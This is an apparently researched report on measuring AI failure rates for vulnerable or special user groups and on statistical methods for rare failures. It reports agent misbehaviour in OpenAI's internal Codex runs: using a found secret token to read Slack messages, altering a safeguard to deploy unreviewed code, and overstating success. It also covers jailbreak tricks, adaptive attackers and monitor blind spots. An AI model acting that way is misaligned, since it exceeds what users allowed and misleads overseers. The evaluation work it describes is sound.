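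A grader who reads only logged conversations may miss failures that depend on facts the user left out. Estimating the failure rate for a vulnerable group therefore requires some information about its members as well as their prompts.

### People in a mental-health crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis:

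| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, so even 0.15% of them is about 1.35 million people. The rows can't be added together because some people show more than one sign.

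These figures are shares of traffic, w(g), not failure rates, r(g). OpenAI reported failures in live traffic only as relative changes. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut poor responses by 65% for severe mental-health symptoms, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and 80% for emotional reliance. On sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of poor responses fell from 73% to 8%, from 23% to 9% and from 50% to 3%, respectively. Those are cuts of 89%, 61% and 94%, so the results on difficult conversations overstated the improvement in live traffic for the first and third areas.

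To estimate a group's failure rate reliably, the provider has to label both the group and the failures in the same conversations. Combining published figures from separate analyses can give impossible results. GPT-5.4's live traffic had 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns, and about 50 in every 100,000 messages show suicidal signs. If all the failures occurred on those messages, the failure rate there would be 7.4%. But the same calculation for emotional reliance divides 32.1 failures by 30 messages and gives 107%, so the 7.4% isn't reliable either. The message shares are from 2025 and the failures from March 2026, and the two analyses may also define their categories differently.

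The later forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol still uses all traffic as its denominator. OpenAI predicted disallowed mental-health responses in 0.02% of turns, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5. A reader can't tell from these rates how often the model fails users who are mentally ill.

The group is hard to find because it is so small. Suppose 10 in 100,000 messages show signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches nine of them but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. Of the 109 messages it flags, 100 are false alarms. If the model fails on 5% of the real cases and 0.01% of other messages, the measured failure rate for the flagged group is 0.42%, about a twelfth of the true rate. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Judging the responses is also hard. The clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

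The evaluator must also decide whether the group consists of messages or people. If users with signs of psychosis or mania send an average number of messages, only about one in seven of their messages shows those signs. The other six can still be risky. For example, someone in a manic episode may ask how to put all their savings into one company but not mention their mood. A failure rate for people in crisis should therefore cover all their messages, and the grader should be given information about the crisis.

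### Minors

Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that since August 2026 OpenAI has been moving every user it can identify as under 18 to a separate version of its product, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings. A failure rate for minors therefore has to be measured with these protections on, and older figures may no longer apply.

OpenAI first has to work out which users are minors. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates this from how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teen protections.

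The prediction makes errors in both directions. Sherwood News, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder gives the same figure and puts the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million, which would leave roughly 12 million minors with adult settings. Both reports are from early 2026, and the system may have improved since.

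Suppose that minors see a certain failure once in 100,000 turns with the teen protections and 10 times without them. An evaluator who samples only accounts that OpenAI has classed as minors will measure a rate of 1 in 100,000. If OpenAI misses 12% of minors and gives them adult settings, the true rate for all minors is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 10, or about 2.1 in 100,000. More than half of the failures happen to the 12% whom the evaluator did not sample.

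TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes how adults also end up in the teen group. If OpenAI wrongly classed 5% of 800 million adults as minors, the group would contain 40 million adults and 88 million correctly classed minors, so nearly a third of it would be adults.

Errors in age prediction may also be related to the failures the evaluator wants to count. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the general topics a person talks about as one of its signals. A 16-year-old who asks about algebra homework may be easier to recognise as a minor than one who asks for erotic stories, so the minors most likely to receive unsuitable content could be the ones missing from the sample. Williams and colleagues sampled only users who allow their data to be used for improving models. A similar sample would leave out children whose parents have turned off the use of their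 conversations for training, and those parents may well be more cautious than average.

Tests with invented teenagers avoid the problem of identifying which users are teenagers, but they don't measure the failure rate for real teenagers. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of its tests for users under 18. It warns that the test cases are difficult and don't show how often failures occur in typical use.

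*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media before and after the teen version's launch. In one, a tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent's, talked about self-harm for 15 minutes without triggering the promised parental alert. Conversations of up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder didn't trigger one either. This is good evidence that the alerts can miss serious cases. To estimate how often they do, an evaluator would need to sample real conversations in which a child was in danger and count missed alerts per conversation, because no single reply contains the failure.

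### Speakers of less-used languages

Language is easier to identify than age or illness, since it is usually obvious from the prompt. But a language with 0.1% of the traffic would supply only 200 turns in a sample of 200,000. If none of them failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. OpenAI breaks its chat forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol down by kind of failure and not by language, so a Tagalog speaker can't tell whether the forecasts apply to chats in Tagalog.

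An evaluator can translate as many English test prompts as they want, but the translations reflect what English speakers ask. The results may also not generalise across models or wordings, as ROK-FORTRESS found with Korean and English prompts.

The grader may also be worse in a less-used language. If it catches 90% of failures in English and 45% in Tagalog, Tagalog will appear to have half the failure rate of English even if the true rates are the same. A fluent speaker should check a sample of the responses the grader passed as well as those it flagged, because the failures it missed are among those it passed.

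Sorting by language also misses people who speak a language but write to the chatbot in another. Many people in Kenya or India write in English, and the evaluator would count them with users in Ohio. Their English and what they ask about may both differ from those of users in Ohio, which could matter for failures such as wrong legal advice.

### Knowing who belongs to a group

Every way of identifying a group has its own errors and costs to privacy:

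| Source of the label | Typical errors | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Account records, such as a business plan or stated age | False birth dates, shared accounts | Low, since the provider already holds them |
| Prediction from behaviour | Minors classed as adults and the reverse | The provider profiles everyone to find some |
| Selfie or identity document | Few, but many people never verify | A company handles people's faces or documents |
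| What users say about themselves | Silence, lies, role-play | Low, if people chose to say it |
| Inference from the text | False alarms when the group is rare | A label such as "possible psychosis" is itself sensitive |

OpenAI announced its age checks as "a privacy compromise for adults" that it considered worthwhile (404 Media, *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*). Another company, Persona, checks the selfie or document and deletes it within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once it has been verified. People who verify are probably not typical users, because many will be adults who wanted to remove teen restrictions. A failure rate measured on verified adults could therefore give too much weight to people who want the restricted content.

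What users say about themselves is most useful when they have no reason to lie. Someone who mentions being a nurse while asking about a dose probably is one. But someone who wants dangerous information can easily pretend to be a nurse.

A provider can reduce the privacy risk by separating the label from the user's identity. For example, it could label a conversation "predicted under 18", remove the account details, run the simulation, and publish only the totals. A label as sensitive as mental illness should exist only in the evaluation sample, because these steps wouldn't protect the user if the provider also kept the label on the account.

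### OpenAI's own staff

OpenAI has studied one professional group, its own employees using Codex, in unusual detail. It knows exactly who they are and can replay their past tasks. A monitor rates each run's misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is serious misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and level 4 is misbehaviour that was part of a broader misaligned plan.

| Published | Models compared | Runs at level 3 or above |
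|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0.01% for each |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | More for GPT-5.6 Sol, though still few |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 0.135% and 0.063% |

None of the tested models reached level 4 in these simulations. Minor misbehaviour was far more common. In the September comparison, OpenAI's monitor rated 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 13.62% of Astra's as level 1 or 2, often for things like overstating confidence or success.

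The evaluations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ too much to support the more than tenfold rise that the table seems to show. OpenAI warned in July that its severity levels weren't directly comparable with earlier ones, and by September it had expanded the monitor from 6 categories of misbehaviour to 11. The evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 comes from the July comparison, which ran both models on the same prefixes, and from OpenAI's monitoring of real internal use, which showed increases of similar size.

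OpenAI declines to apply any of these results directly to outside users because of "distribution shifts", meaning that outside users' inputs and settings differ from those of its employees. The flagged runs suggest some of the differences. In one, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret token and used it without permission to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a safeguard to deploy unreviewed code. A student with a small project on a laptop has no company-wide messages to expose and no production system to break, so the rate for students could be much lower. But OpenAI's engineers probably supervise their agents more closely than a small business would, and may notice a bad plan earlier.

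The monitor might also underestimate the failure rate for users outside OpenAI if their tasks lead to unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. On 21 real internal runs that staff had rated level 3, it gave that level or higher 97.6% of the time. When OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, to simulate misbehaviour that nobody had listed, the monitor rated fewer than half of the serious cases level 3, though it still rated 95% of them at least level 2.

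The relative difference between two models may carry over to a particular group of users better than either model's rate. Astra had 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. But Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, so a company whose agents often run into missing passwords might see a smaller improvement, or none.

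Other professionals have less evidence for estimating their failure rates. The chat forecasts by Williams and colleagues exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI's tests in simulated workplace software are deliberately adversarial. In those tests, with the default policy on when to ask for confirmation, 8.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs had a harmful outcome that the user hadn't intended, compared with 3.0% of Astra's. An office manager can use these rates to choose between the models, but not to predict how many unauthorised payments either would make in a year.

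### Malicious users

For most groups, last month's prompts are a reasonable guide to next month's, but they are less reliable for malicious users, who change their prompts when a model refuses. Suppose 90% of these users' logged prompts use a role-play trick that worked on the old model, and 10% use a translation trick. The new model never fails on the role-play prompts but fails on 20% of the translation prompts. Replaying the logs gives a failure rate of 2%, but the rate will rise to 20% once the attackers discover what works and all switch to translation.

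Williams and colleagues found that older prefixes caused only modest errors, but this may not hold for attackers. Attackers send so little of the traffic that their behaviour could change completely without much effect on the average.

A better test lets the attacker adapt. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that read the model's answers and change their strategy over several turns. OpenAI reports how often the model gives no unsafe answers in n attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would give no unsafe answers 99% of the time for one attempt but only 37% of the time for 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from each one, so this calculation can't replace the test.

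The grader also has to be right every time. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 safe answers and each attempt gets one answer, a model that gives only safe answers would still appear to fail in about 10% of sets of 100 attempts. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI noted that testing with many attempts requires both the model and the grader to be robust, and told readers to treat the results as directional.

The average failure rate over traffic and the result of a worst-case test can change independently. In the GPT-5.6 card, the forecast for disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, while resistance to adaptive attackers was about the same as for GPT-5.5. A provider needs the forecast to plan how many reports its staff will handle. It needs the attack test to decide whether a model could help a determined person build a weapon. An average of the two would be useful for neither purpose.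 If attackers send 1 in 100,000 turns and succeed 1% of the time, they add only 1 failure in 10 million turns to the overall rate, however serious that failure is.

AILuminate's two imagined users don't cover this case either, because neither of them keeps trying. The benchmark's designers also chose the even split between them, so it isn't an estimate of how many such people exist.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, so an evaluator should test with and without the flag. The result without the flag matters more for a determined attacker, who may be able to avoid it by opening a new account.

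### When to report a group's rate

A provider should report a group's failure rate beside the overall rate when the group gets different settings, when the same failure would harm its members more, or when someone has to make a decision for that group alone. Minors meet all three conditions. They have their own version of ChatGPT, the same failure would harm them more, and a school needs to know how that version behaves. The provider should also state the group's share of traffic, how it identified the members, and the number of turns and failures used to calculate the rate. Without those counts, a reader who sees "100 per 100,000" can't tell that the rate is uncertain because it came from one failure in 1,000 turns.

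If the groups overlap, their contributions can't be added up to get the overall rate. A 15-year-old in a mental-health crisis who writes in Tagalog belongs to three of the groups above. Making a separate group for every combination avoids the overlap but soon leaves too little data in each. Two age bands, ten languages, ten subjects and three subscription plans make 600 groups, so a sample of 200,000 turns averages 333 per group. A group with no failures in 333 turns could still have a failure rate of about 900 in 100,000.

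Comparing models across many small groups also produces false alarms. With 20 kinds of failure and ten groups, there are 200 comparisons between an old model and a new one. The threshold OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 allows up to a 10% chance of a false alarm in each comparison, so up to 20 comparisons could look significant on average even if nothing had changed. Choosing a few groups before looking at the results avoids many of these false alarms, and a surprising difference in any other group is a reason to draw a new sample from that group.

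The number of turns an evaluator needs from a group depends on the group's failure rate. To expect ten failures from the small group at the start of this section, an evaluator needs 10,000 of its turns, or a million turns drawn at random from all traffic. If the provider can identify the group in advance, it can sample those 10,000 directly. If it can't collect that many, it should merge the group with a similar one and report the merger, even though the merged rate may hide a difference between the two groups.

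## Reweighting samples and reaching failures too rare to observe

A sample of prompts rarely has the same mix as the target deployment. An evaluator who knows how the two mixes differ can correct the measured failure rate by weighting the prompts. Many serious failures are too rare to appear in a random sample. Weighting also lets the evaluator sample dangerous prompts on purpose and still estimate the failure rate in deployment.

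### Weighting a sample to match the target

Let S(x) be the probability of the prompt x in the source of the sample and D(x) its probability in the target deployment. The failure rate in the target is

Σ D(x) · p(x) = Σ S(x) · w(x) · p(x), where w(x) = D(x) / S(x)

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. The right-hand side is an average over the source that the evaluator can sample. With n prompts and one response to each, the estimate is therefore

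(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if response i fails and 0 if it doesn't. Failures on over-represented prompts therefore count for less.

Nobody knows S(x) or D(x) for an individual chat message, so evaluators usually divide prompts into strata, such as sensitive and ordinary requests, and weight each stratum as a whole. If stratum g makes up a share D(g) of the target and has f(g) failures among n(g) sampled prompts, the estimate becomes

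Σ D(g) · f(g) / n(g)

Suppose 5% of the conversations in a public collection contain sensitive requests, compared with 1% in the target distribution. The model fails on 200 in 100,000 sensitive conversations and 2 in 100,000 other conversations.

- Raw rate: 0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 2 = 11.9 in 100,000
- Reweighted rate: 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 2 = 4.0 in 100,000

The raw rate is three times too high. To correct it, the evaluator needs only the share of sensitive requests in the target.

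An evaluator who has some prompts from the target but no obvious strata can use a classifier to compute the weights. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on simulated consumer panels, trains a classifier to tell the sample from the target. It then gives each item a weight of (1 − e)/e, where e is the classifier's probability that the item came from the sample. An item with an 80% chance of coming from the sample gets a weight of 0.25 before all the weights are scaled.

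Unequal weights usually make an average less precise. The standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which equals n when all the weights are the same. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* treats an effective size above 10% of n as adequate and advises giving up below 1%.

The table applies the formula to samples of 100,000 conversations, with the same two failure rates as before. The last column gives the size of a random sample from the target that would estimate this failure rate equally well.

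| Sensitive share in sample | Sensitive share in target | Weight of a sensitive conversation | Effective sample size | Expected failures on sensitive requests | Equivalent sample from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.2 | 96,700 | 10 | 162,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 86,100 | 2 | 23,000 |
| 1% | 30% | 30 | 10,500 | 2 | 3,400 |

In the first row, the reweighted sample is better than one drawn from the target, because it contains more conversations of the kind that fails most.

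When the target has more sensitive requests than the sample, the estimate depends on very few failures. In the second row, the evaluator expects two failures on sensitive requests, and each counts five times. The sample has a 13.5% chance of containing no such failures, which would make the estimate about 1.9 in 100,000 instead of 11.9.

The effective sample size doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on the weights, not on where the failures occur. Even the third row, which could describe a companion app, passes the 10% threshold. So an evaluator should also report the number of failures in each stratum.

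### What weights cannot repair

Reweighting relies on two assumptions, which *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) states formally. Every kind of input in the target must also occur in the sample, and the model must behave the same way on a given kind of input in both. Both assumptions fail when the target is agentic work and the sample comes from WildChat.

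Suppose 20% of a coding assistant's traffic is agentic. WildChat has almost no long tasks with tools, so the weight for that stratum would be 0.2 divided by roughly zero. Suppose also that we use WildChat to estimate the failure rate on the other 80% of the traffic, which is chat, and get 4 in 100,000. The overall rate per 100,000 is then 3.2 + 0.2r, where r is the rate for agentic work, which we can't estimate from WildChat. The overall rate is 5.2 if r is 10 and about 203 if r is 1,000.

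An evaluator who stratifies by subject may not notice the gap. WildChat has many conversations about programming, so that stratum gets a reasonable weight. But many of those users pasted in code and asked a question about it, while an agent can run commands and delete files. The weighted sample would match the target's share of programming but still have the wrong p(x) for many programming inputs. Williams and colleagues say that their WildChat results apply to chat and that agentic use would need its own validation.

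In ordinary chat, too, prompts within a stratum can differ between the public collection and the target. In the example, the collection's sensitive requests might come largely from people trying out jailbreaks, while those in the target come largely from worried patients. If the model fails on only 40 in 100,000 of the patients' requests, the true rate in the target is 2.4 in 100,000 rather than 4.0. The prompts may also get harder over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that natural shifts in what users ask correlate with worse performance after deployment.

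Finer strata reduce these differences but leave fewer prompts in each. Some differences may not be visible in the text. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real conversations, found that a message and its surroundings don't reveal whether answering it requires memory of something much earlier, so an evaluator would find it hard to stratify by that need using the text alone.

### The floor set by sample size

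If a failure occurs at rate r, the probability of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − r)ⁿ. When an evaluator has seen no failures, setting this probability to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper bound on the rate. This bound is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A sample of 100,000 conversations with no failures can't rule out failure rates below 3 in 100,000. In a product with a billion messages a day, such a rate could mean up to 30,000 failures daily. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, an evaluator would need to sample about 30 million.

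A test without failures is also weak evidence that a rare failure has become rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 prompts with a rate of 1 in 2,000. A run of 520 prompts without a failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. For rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same run multiplies those odds by about 0.07, which is much stronger evidence.

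The n in the bound counts independent trials. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a rule that an agent never broke in 456 repeated runs of 114 tasks. The upper bound is 2.6% if n is the number of tasks, but 0.66% if every run is treated as independent. Prompts written from the same template are not independent either. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's approximate correction divides n by 1.9, so 100,000 prompts count as about 53,000 independent ones.

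*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% is ambiguous without a denominator or a rounding rule. A rate of "0.0%" could mean no failures, but it could also mean four in 10,000 trials or 40 in 100,000.

The floor is higher when the sample and the target differ. If the evaluator finds no failures, the bound for the target is the largest importance weight times 3/n. In the second row of the table, the bound would be 15 in 100,000, because all the undetected failures could be on sensitive requests, which are five times as common in the target. If a kind of use is missing from the sample, its weight is infinite and there is no bound. Kaur makes the same point with an extreme case in which failures occur only on prompts that users almost always send but the test almost never includes.

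Finding a failure that nobody has listed requires an even larger sample. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in a sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing one. Under these assumptions, the lowest rate they could detect with about 700,000 conversations was 2.86 in 100,000, nearly seven times the 3/n bound for a known failure in the same sample.

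### Sampling more where failures are likely

For a known danger, an evaluator can estimate failure rates below the floor by drawing extra prompts from the strata where the danger is likely to occur, then applying the stratified formula. When failures are rare, the estimate is most precise if each stratum's sample size is proportional to D(g) · √r(g), where r(g) is the stratum's failure rate.

For the target with 1% sensitive requests, the best design takes about 9% of the sample from them. This is only as precise as a random sample 1.7 times as large, because half the failures happen on ordinary requests. If ordinary requests failed only twice in 10 million, the best design would draw half its sample from each stratum and be as precise as a random sample about 25 times as large. The gain therefore depends on how well the strata separate failures from everything else.

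The evaluator doesn't know the failure rates in advance, but can adjust the sampling as results arrive. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) estimates failure rates for models that write code. It includes a method that gives more of the remaining budget to strata with high or uncertain rates.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that Pinterest has used daily for more than a year to measure how often users see posts that break its rules. A model gives each post a risk score, and the system draws posts with probability proportional to their views multiplied by that score. It then weights each sampled post by the inverse of its selection probability, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. With the same number of labels,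 these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by roughly another 15% but reduced the effective sample size to 8% of the sample. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because low-scoring violations were very unlikely to be sampled and carried enormous weights when they were.

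Pinterest scores posts that already exist, whereas an evaluator of a new model has to score prompts before the model has answered them. A score based on the old model's failures may miss new kinds of failure, such as GPT-5.1's use of its browser as a calculator, which would probably have shown up on prompts that looked harmless. Giving every prompt some minimum chance of selection keeps the estimate unbiased, but a single failure on a prompt scored as low-risk may then count as dozens of failures in the estimate.

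Suppose a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, and only on questions about weapons, which make up 1 in 10,000 conversations. The failure rate on those questions is then 1 in 1,000. A provider could run a lightweight classifier over 100 million logged conversations, pick out the 10,000 about weapons, and have the new model answer only those. The provider would expect ten failures, enough for a rough estimate.

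The smallest failure rate the provider can detect in the other 99.99% of traffic hasn't changed. If the provider samples 100,000 of those conversations and finds no failures, their failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which is 300 times the rate it has just estimated. The estimate describes the whole product only if the failure doesn't happen elsewhere.

The evaluator must also record how likely each prompt was to enter the sample. *RealCompanion* has one group of messages drawn in proportion to traffic and others enriched with messages likely to need memory. It uses only the proportional group to estimate rates for the traffic. Pooling the groups would give a rate that describes neither the traffic nor the enriched groups. Williams and colleagues suggest that future deployment simulations could reach rare failures through stratified sampling with a correction, but they haven't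 tested this.

### Correcting the grader with a few human labels

Weights don't remove the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags 10 in 100,000 good responses, the reweighted rate in the example rises from 4 to about 14 in 100,000. Prediction-powered inference corrects such errors by having people check a random subset of m responses:

corrected rate = grader's rate − (false alarms − missed failures) / m

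People count the grader's false alarms and missed failures in the subset they check. Combining these counts with the grader's results works well for common failures. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good responses. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that 100,000 graded responses and 1,000 human checks give a standard error of about 0.39 percentage points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give 0.69, and people would have to label about 3,200 responses to match the combined method.

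A random subset is nearly useless for rare failures. In the example with a true rate of 4 in 100,000, the same 1,000 checks would leave a standard error of about 32 in 100,000, because most subsets contain none of the grader's mistakes. Stratifying by the grader's verdict works better. People can check all 14 or so responses that the grader flags in every 100,000, which removes the false alarms. Missed failures are harder to rule out. If people check 1,000 of the responses that passed and find no failures, the 3/n bound still allows up to 300 missed failures in 100,000.

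Several papers from 2026 adapt the method to failure rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes a stratified version, which can help when the grader makes more mistakes on some subjects than others. *Noisy but Valid* shows how to test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit, which suits an operator who has to accept or reject a model.

These methods still need enough human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered estimates can be worse than classical ones when labels are very scarce, and it sets a minimum of 15 labels for its software. That may be a start for a failure that happens a third of the time, but it doesn't help with one that happens 4 times in 100,000.

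### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Jones and colleagues get below the floor by measuring p(x) for each prompt instead of counting failures. The highest probabilities in a small sample can help predict how high they will go in a larger one. The method has four steps:

1. Measure p(x) for each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)).
2. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, find the share of queries that score at least as high.
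3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log(share) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues have theoretical reasons to expect this pattern, but they rely mostly on its fit to the data.

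The line means that the logarithm of the worst p(x) shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will fail about once in 500 tries and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

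When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, including some with only 100 test queries, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, and the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

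Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 100 to 500 times per query, and counted those that contained a key ingredient or step. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold.

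The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure among n queries, which depends on more than the worst query. They combined measured failure probabilities for most queries with extrapolated values for the most dangerous ones. Starting from 1,000 queries, these forecasts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or about 20-fold. A developer may be able to use them to judge whether to expect any failures, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many.

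The forecasts also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small sample can miss rare prompts that are unusually effective. If 1 in 10,000 queries uses such a trick, a test set of 900 has a 91% chance of containing none, while 90,000 deployment queries will include about nine. The ten highest scores in the test set would then come from other prompts, and the line through them might not predict how well the trick works.

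### Sampling responses from an altered model

Measuring a small p(x) by brute force is expensive, since a prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries needs around 100,000 responses to show ten failures. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by sampling from an altered version of the model that fails much more often. They then weight each failure by how likely the original model was to write the same response:

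estimated p(x) = (1/k) Σ [P(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x)] · fail(yᵢ)

Here P and Q are the probabilities of response yᵢ under the original and altered models, k is the number of responses, and fail(yᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose 300 of 1,000 altered responses fail, and each failing response was 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 0.3 in 1,000, or 3 in 10,000.

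This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, both on harmful questions and on leading questions meant to bring out flattery or invented facts. Angell and colleagues could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from just 500 responses.

The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes gives dangerous advice as a story and the altered model almost never does, most samples will contain no such stories and the estimate will usually be too low. The researchers also couldn't check their smallest estimates, some below one in a billion, against brute-force runs of 10,000 responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside evaluators of commercial models can't use it. The experiments didn't cover reasoning models or conversations with several turns.

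Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure a rare failure in an altered model where it is common, then extrapolate back to the original model. One of their tests looks for code that compares secret tokens in a way that can leak information. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and the method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 using roughly 1,000 labelled responses.

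Reichherzer and colleagues also compared extrapolation with importance sampling. Importance sampling was more accurate for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. For longer functions with several kinds of failure, it sometimes made large errors that extrapolation avoided. Chat responses can also fail in many ways, so the success of importance sampling on short code may not carry over to them.

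In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They regularly shift the sampling budget towards unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in a failure. They identify these responses from the model's internal representations, so this method also needs more access than an ordinary user has.

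All three methods reduce the number of responses an evaluator must sample per prompt, but they don't reduce the number of prompts needed. If a model fails equally often on every prompt, importance sampling on a handful of prompts could give an accurate failure rate. If it always fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest, importance sampling would give zero on nearly every prompt, and the evaluator would still need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including one on which the model fails.

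### The same question in different words

Angell and colleagues also measured how much p(x) depends on wording. They had xAI's Grok-3 rewrite 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to get past the tested models' refusals. These rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst of the 25 rewordings.

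Picking the highest of 25 estimates somewhat exaggerates the effect. But when the researchers sampled directly from the original model, the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner, so chance doesn't explain the whole difference.

A precise p(x) for one wording may therefore be a poor estimate of how often the model fails on the question in actual use. Suppose users choose between only those two wordings of the xenophobia question. If 1 in 25 uses the worse one, the failure rate on the question is about 1.1%. If only 1 in 10,000 does, the rate is about 0.003%, which is 400 times lower. Importance sampling can accurately measure the failure probability of each wording, but it can't measure how often people use each one.

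Angell and colleagues show that estimates for some prompts can predict the worst case among others. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and used them to predict how likely the remaining 70% were to include a prompt above a given level of risk. The predictions were accurate, but the task was easy because Grok-3 had written all the rewordings and, with 25 per question and a random split, almost every question had some in both sets. Real users would ask new questions as well as reword these ones.

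A provider could search its logs for different wordings of the same request and measure p(x) on each one. An outside evaluator could look for similar messages in a public collection, but might find only a few for a given request. The evaluator could generate more rewordings with a model, but these would only approximate how people write, and the evaluator would still have to decide how much weight to give each wording.

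## Checking a predicted failure rate against traffic after release

A failure rate measured on a curated list describes only that list, so no later event can prove it wrong. A predicted rate for a real product over stated weeks is different, because those weeks arrive and the provider can count the failures. The check has four steps:

1. Before release, the developer freezes the list of failures, the graders' instructions, a forecast for each failure, the dates of the live sample and the rule for scoring.
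2. It releases the model.
3. It draws a sample of live conversations from the chosen dates and runs the same graders on the replies.
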